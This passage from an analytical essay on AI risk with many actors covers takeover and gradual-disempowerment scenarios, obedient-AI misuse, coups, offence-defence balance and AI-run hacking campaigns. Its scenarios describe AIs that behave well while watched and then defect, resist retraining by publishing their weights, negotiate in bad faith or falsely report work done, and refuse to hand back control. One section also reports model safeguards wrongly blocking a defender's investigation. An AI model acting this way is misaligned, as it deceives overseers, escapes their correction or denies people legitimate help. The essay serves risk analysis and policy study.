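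This depends heavily on how well Agent-4 can resist retraining. Today's open models are easy to alter, so if a misaligned model published its weights now, it might soon encounter altered versions of itself. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* assumes that a much more capable model could protect its goals, which is an open question.

By late November 2027, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI (now called Deep-2) think they have a 10% chance of taking over. They provoke an international crisis but fail to start a large enough war, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages 25% for the United States and its allies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* explains the misaligned AIs' generous share by how much each side fears a war. Elara-3 and the Americans want to avoid mass death, while the misaligned AIs are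 willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they wait.

The exact split is hard to believe, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A party that can do terrible damage and has little to lose can get a larger share than its chance of winning would justify. So people can improve their position by limiting the damage AIs could do, for example with better defences against engineered diseases, even if they can't make the AIs weaker.

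The deal is hard to enforce at first. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Consensus-1 can run only later, once there are enough new chips. The author had tried other endings and was surprised to arrive at one so similar to the slowdown ending, but admits taking Consensus-1 from the original story and doesn't know whether the similarity shows anything about reality. The author also chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. The two scenarios are related and use the same device, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

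Kokotajlo's team, which wrote *AI 2027*, doesn't think that safety requires a single developer either. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly. The plan keeps several actors and tries to remove the race between them.

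### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control without any AI planning to seize it. Christiano described two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, AI makes institutions much better at achieving what they can measure, but what people care about is harder to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime but not actual crime, and companies report profits while their owners have less and less real control. The figures all look good, and people gradually lose the ability to notice what is wrong or correct it.

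In the other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helped them do well. They behave well while people can still correct them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes many automated systems to fail at once, and the influence-seeking ones stop cooperating. They don't have to agree on a plan beforehand, because each may see that people can no longer punish it.

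Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In his main story, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another instead of with people. Firms that slow down to consult humans lose business. Together, the automated companies eventually use up resources that people need to live, although no single system has the goal of harming anyone.

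For example, suppose two competing hospital firms each earn 100 and spend 95, and having staff check every AI decision would add 8% to a firm's costs. If only one firm does the checks, it spends 102.6 and loses money, while its rival makes a profit of 5. Both might prefer that everyone check, but neither can afford to go first. A law requiring both to check would solve this, because both could then raise their prices.

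In the discussion of Critch's essay, Christiano objected that the failure comes mainly from AI systems that don't serve the people they work for. An AI manager that acted for its shareholders would warn them that the economy was about to make the planet uninhabitable. Critch's point still applies when one firm's warning can't change what the others do, but the shareholders would at least know that they need a law or a treaty.

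*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to the whole of society. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending, taxes and military service. If AI can supply most of this, institutions have less reason to act on what people want. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers gain wealth, use it to influence the state, and weaken the laws that might have protected workers.

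Oil-rich states offer some support for this, since a government funded by oil revenue can often ignore its citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy, so strong institutions can survive the loss of one source of pressure on a government. Critics can also point out that people would still own companies and vote, and that a slow change gives them time to react. AI advisers might help them understand what is happening, if the advisers are honest.

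People seem quite likely to lose influence gradually if AI replaces most human work. A permanent loss of control is harder to establish, because people would have to become unable to take power back when they noticed. Misaligned systems could make the loss permanent. If they run the banks, the power grid and much of the army, they may not need to plot a takeover, only to refuse when people ask for control back.

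Widely available weights make this problem harder to regulate. A government can set rules for five large developers, but it would have to make everyone who runs a copy comply with a duty to keep humans in charge. But a hospital that can choose among many models can replace a bad one more easily than a hospital with only one supplier.

### Which premises survive

| Premise | With many actors | What it now needs |
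|---|---|---|
| AI systems are capable of taking control (1) | Survives | Enough capability in one system or a coalition |
| At least one is misaligned (2) | Survives, and becomes more likely | Nothing new |
| It has a reason to seize power (3) | Mostly survives | A reason to prefer that gamble to a safe share offered by humans |
| Nobody discovers and fixes the problem (4) | Needs new support | Rivals that stay silent, or warnings that nobody believes |
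| Nobody stops it (5) | Needs new support | A decisive lead, a stable coalition, or deep human dependence on AI |
| Humans get no lasting share of power (6) | Needs new support | No winner that represents humans, and no human promise or threat worth bargaining over |

The premise that nobody stops the AI is the hardest to defend when there are many actors, but it can still be defended. The evidence that one AI could gain a decisive lead is currently weak. A stable coalition requires AIs to trust each other, and nobody has shown that systems with different owners and goals can do this. People's dependence on AI requires the least from the AIs, since people are already creating it for ordinary commercial reasons.

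Rivalry between AIs gives people real bargaining power if several independent systems reach similar ability while people still control the chips and can check what the systems report. But having many AIs may be little safer than having one if they become able to make binding deals with one another before any of them reliably represents humans.

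## What if every system obeys its owner?

Suppose developers solve the alignment problem in the narrow sense, so that every AI does what its owner wants. The hospital firm's system books patients properly, the military's system plans operations for its commanders, and the criminals' system steals for the gang. Any catastrophe would then have to come from what the owners want or how they treat one another, and several writers think that risk is still serious.

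### Herd's argument in four steps

The alignment researcher Seth Herd set out the case in a 2024 essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* In outline:

1. The first AIs with general human-level ability will take orders. The people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone's average. Obedience is also an easier target than good values, because an owner can halt and correct an obedient system when something goes wrong.
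2. Nobody will use the first such AI to stop the others.
3. AIs that can improve themselves will therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. Eventually one owner will order an AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

Alignment researchers use the term "pivotal act" for an action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Herd doubts that the first owner would manage one if AI improves gradually. An early system would have to hack and sabotage rival projects, then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try.

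In the last step, Herd imagines an AI that secretly builds automated factories, underground or off the planet if necessary, and improves itself until it has a weapon that will work. He expects that the first owner who abandons all restraint will win, which gives every owner a reason to go first.

Open weights make the early steps more likely. As one reader commented, people can easily turn an open model with good values into one that just follows orders. People can cheaply remove refusals from today's models, which supports this.

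Another commenter saw a contradiction. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act was possible after all, and if a pivotal act is too hard, a later attacker shouldn't win either. A model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein helps here. They designed it for AIs that act for themselves, but it works for orders too. If $T_A$ is the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack, $T_D$ the time needed to prepare a defence, and $L$ the defender's lag, the attack succeeds when

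$$T_A < L + T_D.$$

With a lag of 15 days, a 3-day defence and a 30-day attack, the defender is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If AI later cuts the attack time to 10 days and the lag stays the same, the attack succeeds on day 10, before the defender is ready. So Herd's steps are consistent if attack time falls faster than the lag. But for two owners of the same published model, the lag $L$ is close to zero, and the attacker wins only if attacking takes less time than defending. One commenter accepted that attacking is faster in biotechnology but saw no reason to expect this in every field.

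Other readers pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, which would include a warning if a fight was likely to ruin everyone. That should help with owners who would start a war by mistake, but it does nothing about an owner who wants to ruin everyone.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. He thought people could survive with a handful of such AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found a way to coordinate that no human has thought of. His remaining hope was that the danger would become obvious to the first leaders who talked to a superhuman AI. They would ban further development, share the benefits so that other governments accepted the ban, and enforce it with their own AI. That AI would also help them build a successor that acts on human values in general and no longer takes orders, so a later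 tyrant couldn't use it. This amounts to a pivotal act by a coalition, a step Herd thought a single owner would probably not take.

### One reckless owner is enough

The last step of Herd's argument relies on large numbers. If each of $N$ owners has an independent chance $q$ per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{NT}.$$

For $q = 0.1\%$ this gives:

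| Owners | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Ten owners over a century carry the same risk as 1,000 owners in one year, so keeping the number of owners small only delays the danger unless $q$ also falls. With 1,000 owners, holding the yearly risk at 1% would require a $q$ of about 1 in 100,000 for each owner.

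Nobody knows the real value of $q$. Nuclear weapons offer a rough comparison. Since Nagasaki, nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without using one in war. If each state had a 0.1% chance per year of using one, the probability of no use over that period would be about 61%. At 0.5% per year, it would be about 8%. So the record fits the assumed rate but doesn't rule out a much higher one. It also covers only states.

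Owners' decisions are probably not independent, because owners live through the same crises. Suppose $q$ is 0.01% in nine years out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth, a crisis year. The average is still 0.1%, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe with 1,000 owners falls from 63% to about 19%, because the dangerous decisions cluster in the same years. The chance over ten years is still 87%.

A fixed rate is doubtful too. The first ten owners of a very capable AI would probably be governments and large companies with much to lose, while the thousandth might be a cult, so the average $q$ would rise as $N$ grows. But $q$ is the chance that an owner tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and better defences would lower the chance of success for every owner.

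$N$ should also include only owners who could cause a catastrophe. If that takes 10,000 AI agents working at once, perhaps a few hundred organisations have the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3 at that scale. If one copy is enough, tens of thousands can afford to run it. The calculation shows that a world with that many capable owners can't rely on nearly all of them being responsible, but it isn't a forecast, because $N$ depends on how many agents a catastrophe takes.

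### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the same argument about technology in general. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but in any large population some would, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity or for extortion, and cities would be destroyed until the police could stop nearly everyone who tried.

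Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its current state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no global authority can reliably solve coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

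He sorts the vulnerabilities into types, and three of them have a counterpart among AI owners.

| Bostrom's type | His illustration | Counterpart with obedient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1: destruction becomes easy | Home-made nuclear bombs | One of many owners orders an engineered epidemic |
| 2a: powerful actors have a reason to destroy | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Two states each gain by attacking before the other does |
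| 2b: many small harms add up | A much worse version of global warming | Companies automate people out of decisions because their competitors do |

Herd's argument combines the first two types, since the last owner in it could be a madman or a calculating government. Screening owners might keep out the madman, but it is useless if any sensible owner in that position would have good reason to attack.

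How hard an attack is to carry out matters as much as the damage it does. Bostrom compares a group of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small nuclear bomb with a group that needs a year to make a pathogen that kills billions. Most cities would probably survive in a world with groups of the first kind, but one success by a group of the second kind could end civilisation. An obedient AI is dangerous because it can supply the skill that violent groups often lack. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

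Bergal raised a similar worry, based on how machine learning spreads. Large organisations make most of the progress, small teams reproduce it soon afterwards with far fewer resources, and the field's openness makes secrets hard to keep. In her scenario, many people can build unsafe AIs before anyone can build a safe one. The worry also applies to obedient AIs if some owners are as dangerous as an unsafe AI.

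### Why sensible owners might fight

Owners who don't want destruction may still go to war. A common explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. AI fits this well because the same model can search a military's own networks for flaws to repair or a neighbour's for flaws to exploit, and the neighbour can't see which it is doing.

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considered this incomplete, because two frightened states could still make a deal. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A share $x$ for A is then better than war for both if

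$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

If two sides, A and B, are evenly matched and war would do each of them damage worth a tenth of what they are dividing, any division that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both than fighting. Since war always does some damage, such a deal always exists in this simple case. Fearon therefore asks what stops rational leaders from reaching one.

Sometimes the reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and each gains by exaggerating. In 1904 Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. With those estimates, no deal could satisfy both sides. Japan knew how good its army had become, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's word alone, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

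AI currently makes this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help estimate the size of a data centre but can't show what its chips are running. Judging a rival's capabilities is even harder when developers keep their best models internal. AI delegates might help if both sides let a trusted system examine their secrets and report only its conclusion. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the parties still can't promise not to exploit what they learn.

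*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a defender does worse with an informed AI than with no AI. This can happen because an attacker who expects the defender to be informed may act differently. If the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing, the defender would be no worse off than with no AI. But once the AI has seen the facts, it has a reason to disclose them.

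### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation is that one side may have a reason to break the deal later. He compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter betrayal, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

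Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and $p_s$ its chance if B does. A peace that needs no enforcement is possible only if

$$p_f - p_s < c_A + c_B.$$

If A wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 30% when it strikes second, the difference is 0.4. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the stakes, no division of the stakes is stable. If the damage would be 0.3 each, peace can last as long as A gets between 40% and 60% of the stakes. In Herd's last step, whoever strikes first almost always wins, so the difference is close to 1, and peace can last only if the combined damage from war would be about as large as everything at stake. Nuclear war is that destructive, but Herd fears that a superintelligent AI could protect its owner and a few favourites during an attack, which would reduce the damage to the attacker and remove the deterrent.

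Fearon warns against taking the extreme case too literally. He finds no European leader who reasoned in July 1914 that the advantage of striking first made war inevitable, even though leaders believed strongly in that advantage. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle. AI could narrow that range further by making surprise attacks on an opponent's communications more effective. But it would widen the range if it mainly helped states hide and protect their weapons, as missile submarines did in the 1960s.

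A shift in power causes a similar problem without a surprise attack. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A will have a 90% chance of winning once it has a much better AI. In a war, each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes, whoever wins. B can therefore expect 40% by fighting now. If it waits, A can demand everything, because B's 10% chance of winning would only offset its losses from the war. A would willingly promise B 45% to prevent an attack now, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it had the better AI.

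In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They see two obstacles. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful, and well-meaning leaders may change their minds or be replaced. Patell and Guest doubt that any of the measures they discuss would fully reassure rivals who were certain that America would gain overwhelming power and want to crush them. But rivals are unlikely to be certain of either, and may expect to catch up eventually, so a promise that only somewhat reassures them could be enough to prevent a war.

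*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* proposes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave. It also suggests better lie detectors for testing whether leaders mean what they sign, and an AI that refuses to help its country disempower others. Such an AI could serve as a very strong commitment, but it would no longer simply obey its owner. The owner could also retrain it in secret or run a different copy, so a rival would have to verify which weights were running on which chips for as long as the promise mattered. States can't do that today. Obedient AI therefore makes commitment harder for now, though better verification could reverse this.

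*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that negotiate in bad faith on behalf of owners who have committed to fair dealing, because each agent interprets the commitment as it goes along. An agent might claim to have finished a job it hasn't, or build trust over many small deals and then cheat in the most valuable one. Researchers have observed bad-faith bargaining in simulated trading. An owner who only told its agent to "get the best deal" may not know that the agent is damaging the owner's reputation.

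The remaining possible cause of war is a stake that can't be divided, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon found this less convincing than the other explanations, because rulers can compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer drawing lots to war, for example, but whoever loses the draw then has a reason to fight anyway. Even if control of the only superintelligent AI seemed indivisible, its products would be easy to share, and AI negotiators might find divisions that people would miss. AI therefore probably makes this cause of war less serious, as long as someone can enforce the settlement.

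### When nobody wants the conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the dangers of many interacting AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Obedient AIs mostly come into conflict because their owners do. Miscoordination can happen even when the owners want the same thing. For example, two militaries might both want to avoid war, but each one's system could mistake the other's defensive alert for preparation for an attack. Collusion can benefit owners at everyone else's expense. In one of the paper's case studies, the German retail petrol market, pricing algorithms may keep prices high without any agreement between the companies.

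Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. Two of them, "information asymmetries" and "commitment and trust", are close to Fearon's two main causes. A third, destabilising dynamics, adds to Fearon's account and matters a lot here. It includes systems that react to one another faster than people can follow. The leaders in Fearon's account have time to think, but if two armies let their AIs respond within seconds, a war could start before either government had decided anything. The other four factors are network effects, selection pressures, emergent agency (a group that behaves like an agent even though its members don't) and multi-agent security.

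The number of possible conflicts between pairs of owners also grows faster than the number of owners. Ten owners make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. Most pairs will have nothing to fight about, but 1,000 owners could not negotiate a separate treaty for every pair.

### The danger of too few owners

Reducing the number of owners gives those who remain more power over everyone else. In a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that obedient AI is a catastrophic risk for this reason. Misaligned AI is most dangerous while people are learning to build AI safely, but obedient AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, since even a benevolent owner may change or lose control to someone worse. A dictator could use obedient AI to watch the population, crush opposition and conquer rivals, and perhaps to live much longer.

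Laws about who may use the AI would offer only limited protection. If the system obeys the head of government, it would still obey one who ignored the law. Other people would have to enforce the limits against someone whose power the AI has greatly increased.

Today a coup needs the cooperation of many people. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 officers and officials, each with an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. If AI lets the plotters manage with 20 people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real officials don't act independently, and coups often succeed because soldiers follow whichever side seems to be winning, but a plot that needs fewer people is still less likely to be exposed. This is the reckless-owner argument in reverse, because one participant who exposes the plot protects everybody.

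*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal only to him. Someone inside a developer could plant a secret loyalty in systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The paper recommends that AIs refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems. The audits would be harder than they sound, because there is evidence that standard questioning can miss a planted loyalty.

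Friederich proposes that developers stop aiming for obedience. He wants liberal democracies to develop AI as an "intergenerational social project" that serves people and respects their rights but resists capture by anyone, somewhat like a university system or a constitutional court. This would address the problem of a dictator, but an AI that resists a would-be tyrant might also resist people trying to correct a mistake in its values. Anyone who got hold of its weights could also try to train away its independence. Friederich now thinks the development of such AI may have to slow down radically.

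### Herd and Buterin

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears concentrated control of AI. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, so that people could be safe without giving anyone that much power.

Responding to an interview with Buterin, Herd admitted that he used to dismiss this fear. He had assumed that governments wouldn't notice the importance of advanced AI in time to seize it, and that nobody would be able to control a superintelligent AI. He now expects governments to take over the important decisions and the systems to obey. The people who most want power tend to get it, so centralised AI could fall into the wrong hands and lead to a permanent dictatorship.

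Herd still prefers a few trustworthy owners to many. When a reader proposed 100 AIs that would keep one another in check, he replied that the balance would be too unstable to last more than a few years, because attacking is easier than protecting. Another reader thought the AIs would merge their interests peacefully, since war is wasteful and they could easily become transparent enough to one another to agree on fair terms. That transparency would remove the private-information problem, but it wouldn't by itself guarantee the weaker side anything after the merger.

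Herd acknowledges that a democracy in charge of such an AI has to fail only once for a tyrant to take control of it. He answers that the democracy only has to last until the AI has helped people build a successor with good values. The longer that takes, the less reassuring his answer is. If the trusted government has a 1% chance per year of falling to a tyrant, the risk is about 5% over five years and 18% over twenty. The plan also works only if the people in charge give up their power at the end.

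### One owner, a few or very many

| Danger | One owner | A few owners | Very many owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Unlikely in any one year, but nobody can resist it | Moderate, as owners can watch one another | Very high if a single owner can cause a catastrophe |
| War | Low once the owner dominates, high while others can still prevent it | The main danger, though treaties are manageable | Many possible conflicts, and treaties with everyone are impossible |
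| Tyranny | The main danger | Serious at home, with rivals abroad as a limit | Low at first, but fear of misuse could lead to mass surveillance |

Hardly anyone wants a permanent single owner. Bostrom argues that only far stronger policing and global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world. He sees this as a reason to favour a more unipolar world order, but treats it as one consideration among several. Some people who are more relaxed about a single ruler expect AI to create so much wealth that the ruler could keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost to himself. That is possible, but everyone would then depend on the kindness of someone who no longer needs them.

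Herd favours few owners because he fears misuse most. Bergal also thinks catastrophe is much more likely if more than a few well-resourced actors can build AI, but she worries about unsafe systems rather than misuse of obedient ones. Buterin wants power spread widely because he fears tyranny, and he relies on defensive technology to contain misuse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also lean towards several AIs, since humans might find allies among them, and they name persistent conflict as the main exception. But their argument is about AIs with goals of their own, so it gives little support to handing an obedient AI to thousands of people.

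The best number of owners depends mostly on whether one owner with modest hardware can cause a catastrophe that the others can't stop. If one can, having very many owners is the worst option, and having a few who can inspect one another looks best. Otherwise, the case for restricting ownership is much weaker, and tyranny becomes the larger worry. Current open models alone probably don't enable a small group to cause such a catastrophe, so their wide distribution is easier to defend than the same distribution of much stronger models would be.

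Counting owners also misses how many people within each one have a say. A commenter on Herd's response to Buterin observed that Western governments have done well partly because power is divided and many people can block a decision. An AI that obeys one person lets that person act without their agreement. If ten companies' AIs each obey a chief executive, ten people are in charge. A state counts as only one owner, but if its AI refuses certain orders unless a legislature and a court both agree, hundreds of people have the chance to object.

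## Can defenders keep up when attackers hold similar models?

A world with many AI owners is much safer if the other owners can stop one that attacks. Whether they can depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. This balance varies with the type of attack. A model might help the hospital firm repair its network faster than criminals can break in, but do little to protect its patients from an engineered virus. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple mathematical models to show that the balance can also shift when both sides just do more of what they were already doing.

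### Why more effort can help either side

Their software example concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker has found and the people who could fix them haven't. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them, and the defender independently finds $D$. The attacker can then expect to have

$$S = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in total, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More effort on both sides first helps the attacker, who benefits from gaps in what the defender has checked, and then the defender, who eventually leaves no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, because a large enough army can hold a whole border. They don't expect it in missile attacks on a ship, since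 the ship probably can't fill the air with interceptors.

The example assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both run the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. The hospital firm can search its own network with Kimi K3 before a criminal does. But the example also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and companies keep writing new software, much of it now with AI.

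A more serious problem is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. If defenders repair only a share $f$ of the flaws they find before an attack, the formula becomes

$$S = A\left(1 - \frac{fD}{N}\right).$$

With $f = 80\%$, the attacker still has 20 usable flaws when both sides find all 100. If $f$ is below one half, every increase in effort by both sides helps the attacker. The outcome therefore depends heavily on real repair times. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, studied attacks on flaws that had a published working demonstration. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the demonstration. A hospital that tests every update for a week before installing it would be too late for most of those attacks.

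Some people are reassured by the lack of a clear long-run trend in deaths from conflict despite centuries of new weapons, which Tabarrok (2023) points to in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept states from using them since 1945. A cult with an engineered virus might not fear retaliation.

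### What attackers have done with DeepSeek

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person still gave instructions at important points.

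It is less clear how often the attacks worked. CrowdStrike's report confirmed activity inside nine organisations. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026). That larger number includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, so the success rate could be between about 4% and 70%.

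The increase in speed is easier to see. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while the AI agents could exceed 1,500. He also told Korean reporters that AI mainly makes existing kinds of attack faster and more numerous, and that organisations can still detect them with good round-the-clock monitoring (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*). A Google researcher saw no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement (iTnews, *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*).

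Faster versions of familiar attacks can still overwhelm defenders, because most organisations don't have anyone watching their networks at night. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, cites a New York Times report that American officials suspect hackers linked to China of using the same software against the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. It adds that security companies around the world are turning away new clients because attacks that use AI have surged. In the formula, $A$ has risen quickly while a shortage of skilled people limits $D$.

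The attackers in this campaign may not have needed open weights. ARTEX, the software that directs the agents, can also connect to closed models, and the group may have paid for DeepSeek's service. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the group may have run models on its own hardware, which would have made the attacks much cheaper. Attackers have also used closed American models for parts of their work. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems.

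Attackers seem to care more about low prices and weak safeguards than about having the strongest model. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told reporters that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek for those reasons. Its researchers had seen no incident with the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. In an alert of 13 November, described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI also found that DeepSeek's cheaper models dominated the attacks it analysed. The FBI warned that ARTEX's AI agents let people with little technical skill run complex operations. ARTEX's developer had withdrawn the code in October, but other people already had copies.

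### When closed models refuse the defender

Open-weight models can also help the victims of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. Investigators have to take malicious code apart to understand it, and their requests for help can look much like requests from the code's author.

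In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that open models let more people find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder. Both sides have a financial interest, since many signatories sell chips or cloud services for running open models and Anthropic sells a closed alternative.

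Hugging Face's experience supports the companies on a narrower point, which is that a defender in an emergency can't wait for a developer to decide that its request is legitimate. Developers could solve this by approving defenders in advance and giving them a less restricted model, but a small hospital may not know that it needs approval until someone has broken in. An open model that it can run or rent immediately is a useful backup. One successful investigation isn't enough evidence to judge whether that benefit outweighs the help open models give attackers.

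### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability the "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between training the best model in the world and matching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, so governments might be able to keep track of the few organisations that can do it. But once a model can help a novice attack a power grid, training another model with that ability gets cheaper every year, so restrictions would have to cover more and more people with less and less hardware. She therefore expects permanent restrictions to fail and prefers to use the available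 time to prepare.

Defenders can get more of that time if developers delay making a dangerous ability widely available, or if researchers predict it earlier. If a closed model gains an ability in April and open models follow in October, defenders have six months. If researchers had predicted the ability from tests in January, defenders would have nine months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case.

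| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A leak reveals the model and Anthropic's plan to give defenders early access |
| April | Anthropic documents the model's large jump in ability but keeps it out of general release |
| June | Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with more safeguards, reaches the public |
| July | Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3, which is still far behind in a British cyber test |
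| August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 |
| November | Tencent and Moonshot AI release new models with reduced offensive cyber skills |

Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Anthropic and Z.ai had both used this time to help defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Finding flaws with a strong model and reporting them before release is the kind of preparation Toner has in mind.

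The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counting from April, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November. The lag could be longer if Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, as K3's weak result in July suggests. If it is nine months, the longest in recent reports, open models would catch up in January 2027. Even nine months is a short time for a hospital that replaces its computer systems every ten years.

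Early access also helps only if the repairs reach the people who need them. If a selected company repairs a popular program, every customer who installs the update benefits, including the hospital. But the hospital's badly configured server is still exposed, because none of the selected organisations is responsible for it. The number of important flaws that remain on machines in use when an open model can find them would be a better measure of progress than the number of organisations with access.

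The October attacks show that many organisations hadn't used earlier buffers well. TeamT5's researchers described the models Chinese hackers had as far less capable than the best American ones, and many of the techniques were familiar. Keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers didn't protect organisations that were still vulnerable to attacks using weaker models.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or critical infrastructure might be too hard to repair in time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. ARTEX is a mild example, because it gave existing models tools and a way to divide up the work. Such an improvement can leave defenders with no buffer, since nobody can recall the weights.

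### Protecting bodies

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work. Their reasoning can still help explain why biology is harder to defend.

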